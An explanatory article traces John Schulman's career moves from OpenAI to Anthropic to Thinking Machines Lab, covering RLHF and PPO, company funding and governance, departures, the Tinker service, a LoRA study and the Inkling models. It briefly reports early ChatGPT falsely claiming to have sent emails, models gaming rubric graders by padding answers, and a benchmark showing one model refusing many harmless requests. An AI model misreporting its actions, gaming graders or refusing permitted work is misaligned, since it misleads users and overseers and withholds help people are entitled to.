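# John Schulman's move from Anthropic to Thinking Machines Lab

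## From OpenAI to Anthropic to Murati's company, August 2024 to February 2025

John Schulman is an American artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and led the creation of its chatbot, ChatGPT. In August 2024 he moved to Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI staff had started in 2021 and that makes the Claude models. He said he wanted to concentrate on AI alignment. Less than six months later he left for Thinking Machines Lab, a new company led by Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024. Schulman is the company's chief scientist.

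Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the values that people intend. For language models, much of that work happens in post-training, which follows the initial training on raw text. Schulman co-led OpenAI's post-training team from 2022 to 2024, and in May 2024 he explained the two stages to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web pages, code and other text. It can then imitate almost any kind of writing and take on almost any persona. Post-training narrows it to one persona, an assistant that answers questions and does tasks. The aim at this stage is to produce answers "that humans will like and find useful", as Schulman put it in Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, rather than to imitate text.

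Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, which they could not do. Schulman recalled that his team fixed the problem with only about 30 examples of the model explaining that it lacked such an ability, and that the correction carried over to many abilities the examples did not cover.

The technique most closely tied to ChatGPT is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several of a model's answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences and use its predictions as a score. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then adjusts the first model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization, or PPO, for the reinforcement learning step, an algorithm that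 Schulman and four colleagues published in 2017.

PPO is designed to stop one large update, based on a few lucky results, from wrecking a working model. For each action (in a language model, each token), the algorithm computes the ratio r of the action's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. It also estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. Training then maximises the average of whichever is smaller, r × A or the same product with r kept between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, once a good token's probability has risen by 20 per cent, raising it further doesn't increase this average, so there is little incentive to move the model far in a single round of training.

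Schulman had therefore worked for years on getting models to behave as people want before he received a title with "alignment" in it in May 2024. He received it after Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. The two had led the company's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people. When he left, Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over its priorities for some time, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and folded its work into its wider research.

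On 28 May OpenAI (2024) announced a board safety and security committee and gave Schulman a seat on it as Head of Alignment Science. *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model* (Axios, 2024) cites a source familiar with the company's thinking, who said that his job now covered both short-term safety and the longer-term superalignment research. In effect he had inherited Leike's responsibilities. The committee could only advise the board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Schulman announced his departure about three weeks before that review was due, so his standing as an alignment researcher owes much more to post-training than to anything he had time to do in the new role.

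In his conversation with Patel that spring, Schulman agreed that it was reasonable to plan for the early arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system that could work much as a human colleague does. He said it might be two or three years off. If it came sooner, developers might have to slow training and deployment and agree on common limits, since a race would tempt each of them to compromise on safety. Patel asked what developers would be waiting for during such a pause, and Schulman admitted he had no good answer. He hoped instead that developers would release a series of slightly more capable models, improve safety at the same pace, and monitor the deployed models closely. RLHF felt "very safe" to him because the model's only objective is to produce text that a person will approve of. He was less sure about training on long tasks with tools, where a model "might have some incentive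 to do a lot of wacky things".

### The move to Anthropic

Schulman announced on Monday 5 August 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, posting on X the note he had sent to his colleagues. *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the text. He wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and to start a chapter of his career "where I can return to hands-on technical work". He expected to find new perspectives at Anthropic and people deeply engaged with the topics that interested him most. He wrote that he was not leaving over any lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, and that company leaders "have been very committed to investing in this area".

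Leike had complained in May of that lack of support. Within three months, two successive heads of alignment gave opposite accounts of OpenAI and went to the same competitor. The accounts may describe different periods. Leike was writing about the preceding years, while Schulman was writing about leaders who had just widened his job and who, according to Axios' source, planned to invest more in the area. A farewell note to colleagues is also unlikely to include grievances. Even so, Leike's example shows that a senior researcher could criticize the company openly on leaving, and Schulman could have avoided the subject, so his choice to defend OpenAI carries some weight.

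Schulman's wish for hands-on work is easier to believe. He had gone from co-leading a team to overseeing all of OpenAI's alignment research and advising its board, a job that leaves little time for experiments. OpenAI was also the only company he had ever worked for, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. NBC DFW quoted the reply to his announcement from Leike, who had already joined Anthropic: "Very excited to be working together again!"

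Little has been published about what Schulman did at Anthropic. The most specific source is *John Schulman*, a short biography from those months on the website of Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It describes him as a researcher working on aligning large language models and lists two interests. One is scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise models on work too difficult for them to check directly. The other is "developing better written specifications of model behavior", with OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitutional AI as examples. The Model Spec is OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and developers then train it on the results.

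Both interests fit the reasons he had given in August. But the biography names no project, paper or team, and Anthropic did not describe his work when he left. He probably joined Anthropic to do alignment research and did some. It is not known how that work went or whether he found the hands-on role he wanted.

### The exit, step by step

The Information, a technology news site, first reported Schulman's departure. According to Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic confirmed it late on Wednesday 5 February 2025 with a statement from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who wrote that the company was sad to see Schulman go but would "fully support his decision to pursue new opportunities". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Leaves Rival Firm Anthropic* (2025) carries the same statement and is timestamped 2:45 a.m. UTC on 6 February, which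 was early evening on the 5th in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based.

Schulman then confirmed on X that he had "left Anthropic last week". He praised the research environment and his colleagues, and said he had chosen "another opportunity that I found extremely compelling". He thanked "Jared, Jan, Dario and others", presumably Kaplan, Leike and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He promised more details in the coming weeks but did not name his next employer.

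Goldman (2025) reported that Schulman was joining Murati in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint*, which Fortune published on the afternoon of 6 February. She cited two anonymous sources who knew of the move from first-hand conversations. Murati's company had not yet announced a name or a clear product direction. A representative declined to comment, and Schulman did not answer an email. Neowin's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman leaves Anthropic* treats his post as confirmation of Goldman's report, but the post confirmed only that he had left. At that point, the only evidence of where he was going came from Goldman's two sources, who turned out to be right.

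Accounts differ on how long Schulman stayed at Anthropic. Goldman and The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's brief stint at Anthropic comes to an end* put it at five months, while Mobile World Live's *Schulman exits Anthropic after 6 month stint* puts it at around six. The difference comes from the choice of dates. Exactly six months passed between his announcement on 5 August and Anthropic's confirmation on 5 February. But a post from the first week of February dated his exit to "last week", the week of 27 January, which is a few days short of six months after the announcement. His August note also didn't give a first day at Anthropic. If he took even a few weeks off between the jobs, he worked there for about five months.

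### How people read it at the time

Goldman wrote that it "remains unclear why" Schulman had left so soon. In his post, Schulman explained what attracted him to the new job and mentioned no dissatisfaction with the old one. That left room for speculation, but there is little published commentary from that week. The LessWrong post began as a place for people to share information about his move to Anthropic. Its author added the February statement as an update without interpreting it.

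TBPN Digest's *John Schulman joins Mira Murati's startup after short stint at Anthropic* (2025), a machine-written summary of commentary from 7 February, offers one explicit theory, that OpenAI's departed leaders disagreed with one another as well as with OpenAI. It argues that if they had agreed on what went wrong there, they would probably have joined forces, but Schulman chose Murati's company over Sutskever's new one. It concludes that dividing them into "pro-safety" and "pro-deployment" camps is too simple. That may be so, but the only evidence is Schulman's choice, which a better role or better pay would explain just as well. The digest also misidentifies Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, as Reflection AI. It mentions money as a general reason why people leave stable jobs for new AI companies, but gives no figure for what Murati offered Schulman.

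Schulman had former OpenAI colleagues at both companies, so old ties could have drawn him to either. Goldman did not propose such ties as his motive for moving, but she listed several people whom Murati had hired from OpenAI. *Thinking Machines Lab*, a later report by Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, names Schulman and four others as the cofounders Murati had recruited by January 2025, all of them from OpenAI. They included Lilian Weng, who had sat with Schulman on the safety and security committee, and Barret Zoph, who had also worked on post-training at OpenAI. Anthropic employed many former OpenAI people as well, including Leike.

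The same report gives some support to the idea that he wanted a founding role. If its date is right, Murati had recruited him as a cofounder before he left Anthropic or within days of his departure. Anthropic, founded in 2021, could no longer offer him that position. Goldman's readers did not have this evidence in February, because her sources could not tell her what his role would be. Still, the fact that he accepted the title is only weak evidence that he had been looking for it.

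There is even less evidence that Schulman quarrelled with Anthropic. Neither he nor Kaplan hinted at a disagreement, whereas Leike had given signs of one with OpenAI nine months earlier. Neither Goldman nor The Decoder reported a quarrel. The warm statements on both sides prove little, since people who part on bad terms also write them.

Schulman's move could suggest that alignment had come to matter less to him. Goldman, The Decoder and Neowin all set his August statement beside the February exit, but none drew that conclusion. He had gone to Anthropic for alignment research and left within half a year for a company that had announced no research aims. But in May 2024 he had described safety to Patel as something developers improve release by release, through training, testing and monitoring. A researcher with that view could expect to work on alignment at any company that trains and releases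 models. It was impossible to judge on 6 February whether Murati's company would give him that chance, because she did not set out its priorities until later that month.

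## The company he joined: aims, funding and staff, 2025 to 2026

Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab publicly on 18 February 2025. The company planned to develop multimodal models, which work with images or sound as well as text, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025). Lightspeed, an early investor, lists six co-founders on its web page *Thinking Machines*. Murati was chief executive, Schulman chief scientist and Barret Zoph chief technology officer, while Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz are listed only as co-founders. The team had about 30 people, including some from Meta, the French company Mistral and other AI labs, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. Reuters reported that 20 of the recruits were researchers from OpenAI.

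On its website, Thinking Machines Lab named three gaps it wanted to close. Scientists' understanding of the most advanced AI systems lags behind what those systems can do. A few top labs hold most of the knowledge of how to train them, which limits both public debate and people's ability to use AI well. And people find the systems hard to adapt to their own needs and values. The company planned to address the first two problems by frequently publishing papers, technical blog posts and code, and the third by building systems that people could customise. It also intended to build models "at the frontier of capabilities in domains like science and programming".

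The company made three safety commitments in the same statement:

- It would maintain "a high safety bar", which meant "preventing misuse of our released models while maximizing users' freedom".
- It would share with the industry "best practices and recipes for how to build safe AI systems".
- It would contribute to alignment work elsewhere by "accelerating external research on alignment by sharing code, datasets, and model specs".

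These promises are vague. The company did not say which kinds of misuse it would block, what tests a model had to pass before release, or what would make it hold a model back. It mentioned "proactive research" on safety, but the only alignment research it specifically promised to support was work by people outside the company.

Even so, the launch statement matches what is known of Schulman's views. Model specs were one of the two interests in his Stanford biography. The company called its approach to safety "empirical and iterative" and expected methods for present-day systems, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring after release, to yield lessons for more capable ones. He had told Patel much the same in May 2024. Sutskever and Leike had started OpenAI's superalignment team on the more pessimistic premise that existing methods would not scale to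 systems much more capable than people. The statement did not mention Schulman's other interest at Anthropic, scalable oversight, which belongs to that line of work.

### Completed deals and reported talks

Murati had been in talks to raise more than $100 million in the autumn of 2024, SiliconANGLE recalled at the launch, but she ended up raising about twenty times as much. In June 2025 Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) put the sum at close to $2 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the other investors included Accel and Conviction Partners. The company announced the deal in July at a valuation of $12 billion, which includes the $2 billion raised in the round, while Bloomberg's $10 billion figure excludes it.

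It was the largest seed round (a young company's first big sale of shares) in Silicon Valley's history, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street also took part, as did the government of Albania, where Murati was born. Albania had to amend its 2025 budget to invest $10 million, half a per cent of the total. The company had no product on sale at the time, so these investors were paying largely for the team.

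By November 2025 the company was seeking up to $5 billion more at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, which drew on anonymous sources. There is no sign that this round closed. Several founding staff left in January 2026, during the talks, and investors told The Information that the news had taken them completely by surprise. The departures may have hurt the fundraising, though no investor has said publicly that the departures ended it.

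The next completed deal was with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models. On 10 March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia had made "a significant investment", without giving the amount. The two companies also agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems over several years, starting in early 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, an enormous amount for a company of about 100 people. Because Nvidia is also the supplier, some of its investment will probably return to it as payment for chips.

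Reports of another funding round followed on 3 September 2026. The first version of The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* put the sum under discussion at $1 billion or more and the company's value, not counting the new money, at no less than $40 billion. Accel was in talks to lead the round. The site then changed the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion and added that Nvidia would supply about half, but many outlets had already repeated the lower figure, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the talks. The firm was well placed to know about them but also had an interest in a high valuation. A $40 billion valuation would be well below the $50 billion under discussion a year earlier.

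Two months later, on 6 November, the round was still in preparation, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* on the Russian business site RB.RU. Nvidia then changed its chief executive, and Garfinkle (2026) reported a week later in *Life after Jensen* that start-ups had begun to brace for less of its money. A round that relies on Nvidia for half its capital is more exposed to such a change than most. Thinking Machines had announced no new round by early December 2026, so its confirmed funding consists of the $2 billion from 2025 and Nvidia's undisclosed sum.

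### Who controls the company

Thinking Machines, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, though in practice only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. The directors may legally put safety ahead of profit, but they don't have to.

Murati's personal powers matter more, since the terms of the 2025 seed round give her a majority of the board's votes by herself. The founding shareholders also hold shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary ones. The company has not published their stakes, but if they owned 10 per cent of all shares, they would have about 92 per cent of the votes.

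OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him days later. According to Built In, Murati had raised concerns about Altman with the board before his dismissal, then signed the petition for his return. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reported that she argued publicly in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks. The board of her own company could not remove her against her will, and the known terms place few checks on her, although later investors such as Nvidia may have negotiated changes.

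Schulman presumably holds some of the founders' shares, but they would not help him much if he and Murati disagreed about whether a model was safe to release, because she would prevail both as chief executive and on the board. The safety commitments of February 2025 depend on her willingness to keep them.

### Who left and who stayed

Four of the six co-founders had left by the end of July 2026.

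| Co-founder | Role at launch | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief executive | Still in the role |
| John Schulman | Chief scientist | Still in the role |
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | Left for Meta, October 2025 |
| Barret Zoph | Chief technology officer | Returned to OpenAI, January 2026 |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | Returned to OpenAI, January 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | Returned to OpenAI, July 2026 |

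Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first tried to buy the whole company. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts his offer at roughly $1 billion, which is strangely low if he made it after investors had valued the company at $12 billion. When Murati refused, Meta recruited her staff individually. It reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch up to $1.5 billion over six years. According to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*, Meta had called that figure "ridiculous", and a Thinking Machines spokesperson said Tulloch was leaving for personal reasons. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that by September 2026 he was leaving Meta after less than a year, having waited only until it launched its Muse models.

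The largest group left in January 2026. On January 14, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, though accounts of his exit differ. About an hour later, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said OpenAI had hired him, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a member of Thinking Machines' founding team. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, the company lost five people that week, four of them to OpenAI.

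Kahn and Goldman reported several reasons for the departures. New labs cannot match the cash that Meta, Google and OpenAI offer, and their shares are riskier. Meta and Google let some researchers turn stock into cash within months, while OpenAI and Anthropic employees could hope for a stock market listing soon. New labs may also struggle to get enough chips for research. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told the reporters that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". The same person said that unclear product plans had caused frustration inside the company, but that this had eased. These explanations are plausible, but much of the evidence comes from one anonymous source formerly of OpenAI, which had just hired the departing staff. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz also joined OpenAI's product side rather than its research division, which suggests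 that the kind of work on offer mattered too.

Two more founding staff left in March. Joshua Gross, who had built the company's first product, a fine-tuning service, went to Meta, and Devendra Chaplot went to Elon Musk's xAI.

Weng left in July for a different reason. She wrote to colleagues that her health could no longer bear the stress and workload, and that she hoped not to be a co-founder in her next job. Constantin (2026) reported in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that she returned to OpenAI within days to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve their own training and that of their successors. Weng had led safety work at OpenAI, and her exit left Schulman as the only remaining co-founder with a background in safety or alignment research.

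Thinking Machines Lab lost most of its co-founders but kept more than two-thirds of its early staff, and it grew to about 100 employees in the meantime. By late July, 13 of 42 founding staff had left, according to *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The total of 42 is larger than the launch team of 30 and probably includes people who joined soon afterwards. The Next Web wrote in April that Murati had lost the majority of the team around which she had built the company, but its own tally was nine people (five at Meta, three at OpenAI and one at xAI), well short of a majority. The company also recruited from Meta, including its current chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, who created the widely used machine-learning software PyTorch and came from Meta's research lab.

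Schulman has been at Thinking Machines for about 22 months, roughly four times as long as he spent at Anthropic. He stayed while rivals made his colleagues large offers, though it is not known whether he received one. He had worked at OpenAI for more than eight years before August 2024. His time at Anthropic is the only short stay in his career, which counts against the idea that he leaves whenever he gets a better offer.

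### One move and the wider flow of researchers

Reliable figures on how researchers move between AI companies are scarce. The Next Web reports that OpenAI retains 67 per cent of its researchers and Google DeepMind 78 per cent, and that Anthropic is winning a "one-sided talent war" against both. The article doesn't give the source of the percentages or the period they cover, and they are hard to use without the period.

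Thinking Machines had kept 29 of its 42 founding staff, or 69 per cent, about 17 months after its launch. Spread evenly over time, that is a loss of about 23 per cent a year. OpenAI's retention figure is similar, at 67 per cent, but its yearly rate of loss depends on the period the figure covers. OpenAI was losing people faster than Thinking Machines if the period is one year (33 per cent a year), and more slowly if it is two (about 18 per cent a year).

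Schulman's career shows why single cases are no substitute for such data. His move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits the general trend that The Next Web describes, but his exit from Anthropic runs against it. His career could therefore be cited as an example of researchers flocking to Anthropic or of Anthropic failing to keep them. Estimating a retention rate would require knowing how many comparable researchers Anthropic employed in early 2025 and how many stayed, but news coverage did not report on those who stayed.

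Few researchers can become co-founder and chief scientist of a company that raises $2 billion within months, so Schulman's choice is weak evidence of what an ordinary alignment researcher would do. Prominent moves are also not independent of one another. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left for the same employer on the same day, and Simo said that OpenAI had been in talks for weeks to hire them, so counting their departures as three separate judgments of Thinking Machines would exaggerate the evidence.

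Schulman left Anthropic, a company known for its work on safety, and within about three weeks was chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a competitor. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a rival. Google DeepMind, by contrast, holds some researchers to such agreements for six to twelve months on full pay, according to The Next Web. Under those terms, Schulman could have missed the launch of Thinking Machines.

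## Tinker and the Inkling models, October 2025 to late 2026

Thinking Machines Lab launched its first product, Tinker, on 1 October 2025. Tinker is an online service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data or rewards. At launch it supported more than half a dozen open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker* (Crouse, 2025) described a private trial that was free at first, with charges to follow within weeks. The company opened the service to everyone on 12 December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025).

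Most fine-tuning services take a customer's data and return a trained model. Tinker's customers write the training loop themselves, on their own computers, and choose the data and the loss or reward (the score that training tries to improve). Tinker manages the many chips that run the computation, according to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, called this division of work "a more clever place to slice up the complexity of post-training". VentureBeat quoted his estimate that users keep about 90 per cent of the control over the algorithm and avoid about 90 per cent of the trouble with infrastructure.

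A training loop on Tinker uses four basic operations:

1. `sample` generates text from the current model.
2. `forward_backward` runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the gradients, which show how each trainable number should change to improve the score.
3. `optim_step` uses the gradients to update those numbers.
4. `save_state` stores the result as a checkpoint, so that training can resume from it later.

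Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, mostly repeats the second and third operations. In reinforcement learning, each round begins with sampling, and the customer's code scores the sampled answers before the update.

In *Inkling*, the July 2026 announcement of its first model, Thinking Machines Lab describes having the model write and run a Tinker job to train itself never to use the letter e. The scoring code gave 10 points to an answer without the letter and none to any other answer. The model apparently wrote practice answers under an instruction to avoid the letter and kept those that scored 10. It then trained on 32 batches three times, for a total of 96 updates. The job took about 27 minutes and produced a checkpoint that passed an automatic test, though the announcement doesn't give an error rate.

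### LoRA and Schulman's study

Tinker doesn't change all of a model's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices, and LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W' = W + γBA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices and γ is a constant. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 32, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 1.6 per cent as many. Their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but it can only express changes that combine 32 basic patterns. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

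This suits a company with many customers, because one server can hold a single copy of a large model and switch between hundreds of small add-ons. Training also takes less memory and computation. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to run the model, N² to pass the error back through it and N² to work out the change to each weight. LoRA replaces the last part with a much smaller calculation, for a total of 2N² + 6NR at rank R. In the example above, that is 68 per cent of the multiplications needed for full fine-tuning.

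The savings would matter little if LoRA produced worse models. *LoRA Without Regret*, which Thinking Machines Lab published days before Tinker's launch, investigates when it does. Schulman is the only named author, and the study is good evidence that he got the hands-on work he had wanted when he left OpenAI.

Schulman and his colleagues trained models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. For every set-up they tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each update, since a badly chosen rate can make either method look worse than it is. In the supervised experiments they used one dataset of instructions and another of worked reasoning, and measured how well the models learned to predict the text. For reinforcement learning they used maths problems and rewarded correct answers.

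On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final performance. Its best learning rate was about ten times higher across 14 models, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Testing LoRA at the full fine-tuning rate would have understated its performance.

LoRA fell behind when a dataset contained more information than the add-on could store. It kept learning, but more slowly. In some settings, large batches also hurt its performance more, and raising the rank didn't help. LoRA also did worse when it was added only to the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, as the original LoRA paper had recommended. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, an attention-only add-on with 250 million parameters did worse than one with 240 million in the MLP layers, which do most of the remaining processing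 and hold most of the weights.

Most surprisingly, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. Schulman attributes this to how little information a reward carries. In supervised training, each token of an example answer supplies roughly one bit, so a 1,000-token answer supplies about 1,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer itself and receives a single score at the end. If the score only marks the answer right or wrong, it supplies at most one bit, however long the answer is.

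The study also gives a formal version. The update is G = S × Adv, where S is the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely and Adv is the answer's advantage, the same measure that PPO uses. S depends on the answer and the current model, and adds nothing about the reward function R. Everything the update reveals about R therefore comes through the advantage:

I(G; R) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ k

Here I is the information that G carries about R, given the training so far, H is the entropy of the advantage (its average information content), and k is the number of values the advantage can take. Model size does not appear in this limit.

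One of the maths experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so training could provide at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 LoRA add-on for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits in each. Schulman predicted that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model that learned from 5.3 million attempts.

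The argument covers only algorithms of this type with one reward per answer, and the reinforcement learning experiments covered only maths, where answers are easy to check. The experiments don't show whether a small add-on can give a model a new set of values as reliably as it improves its maths, which matters for a company that wants customers to use add-ons this way.

Other developers soon tested the findings and mostly confirmed them. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on a small dataset. LoRA again matched full fine-tuning in both kinds of training, and its best learning rate was about ten times higher. Baseten (2025), which hosts models, trained models to write up clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept pace, as Schulman's account of storage limits would predict. Hugging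 Face, the main website for sharing open models, published a guide to repeating the experiments, *LoRA Without Regret*. The rank-1 result is less secure, because The Weekly Kaitchup concluded in *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems* that it held only partially for Hugging Face's SmolLM 3. That model has 3 billion parameters, so neither this test nor mlsquare's is strong evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

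### Inkling

Tinker's customers worked with other developers' models until 15 July 2026, when Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and the model selects six of them for each token, alongside two that are always active. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time, so running it takes much less computation than its size suggests. It accepts text, images and audio and produces text. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens and released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying.

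Thinking Machines Lab stressed that it had built Inkling from scratch, which is accurate for the initial training. Post-training began with synthetic examples from other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) noted. According to the company, this step used a small fraction of the computing power, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Training on a Chinese model's answers could pass on its habits, such as avoiding politically sensitive subjects. The company trained Inkling to answer questions about these subjects directly, and the software company Cognition found in a separate test that the model strongly resisted censorship.

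Part of the reinforcement learning was meant to make the model more honest. One automatic grader checked answers against a list of points that a good answer should contain. Models can exploit the list by adding every claim that might be on it, so a second grader searched the web and penalised false claims. Other training rewarded the model for answering only when it was likely to be right and admitting uncertainty otherwise. This resembles Schulman's work on ChatGPT, though the announcement doesn't identify who at the company did it.

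Thinking Machines said openly that Inkling was not the strongest model available. Its own results, in per cent, compare it with three open-weight models (Nvidia's Nemotron and the Chinese models Kimi and GLM) and two closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 29.7 | 26.6 | 35.9 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
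| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 77.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 82.2 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 79.8 | 81.4 | 76.0 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| FORTRESS, adversarial (refusing harmful requests) | 78.0 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 96.0 | 82.4 |
| FORTRESS, benign (answering harmless ones) | 95.9 | 90.5 | 97.2 | 90.0 | 55.1 | 98.1 |

Inkling was weaker than the Chinese models at expert questions and coding, but better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The company claimed Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of any open-weight model it had compared on FORTRESS, but the lead over Nemotron is too small to mean much. According to NeuronFeed, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 41 points on its overall index, the highest score for an American open-weight model and three points ahead of Nemotron.

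The programmer Simon Willison liked the licence and was glad to see another American competitor to China's open models. But Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, also complained that the model card, where a developer describes a model's training, tests and risks, was "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs". He found almost nothing of interest in the training-data document it linked to.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) supports his claim. It attributes the training data to public sources, third parties and synthetic generation, but names no datasets. The company tested whether Inkling could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including in versions whose refusals it had suppressed. It concluded that the model added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The card doesn't give scores for these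 tests or identify the outside testers, so readers can't verify the conclusion.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin reviewed Thinking Machines' summary of Inkling's training data, which EU law requires. AIAL's *Inkling* (2026) gave the summary a C+ for both transparency and usefulness, mainly because the company had written in general terms where the official template encourages detail. Thinking Machines had promised at its launch to share code, datasets and model specs. It shared Inkling's weights and some code, but said little about the data and described the spec behind the model's safety training as "internal".

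### Smaller and newer models

On 30 July the company released the weights of Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters and uses 12 billion at a time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the model scored 31.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly above the larger Inkling, and also did better at coding. Inkling still had more factual knowledge. The smaller model benefited from better training data and was trained partly by having Inkling score its answers.

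In May, Thinking Machines had previewed its interaction models, which use voice and vision in real time and can listen and speak at once. A second model does the slower reasoning in the background, and the company designed Inkling with that job in mind. According to PulseAugur, an automated timeline of AI news, the idea behind the interaction models closely resembles earlier work by the Chinese company ModelBest.

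The second generation began on 5 November with Inkling 2 Small, which, despite its name, has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time. Thinking Machines Lab at first offered it only through Tinker and, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), planned to release the weights the following week, once external safety testing was complete. Customers could fine-tune the model straight away but could not download the results until then. *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, confirms that the weights were not on Hugging Face on 7 November. This was a more cautious procedure than for the first Inkling, whose weights came out on the day it was announced.

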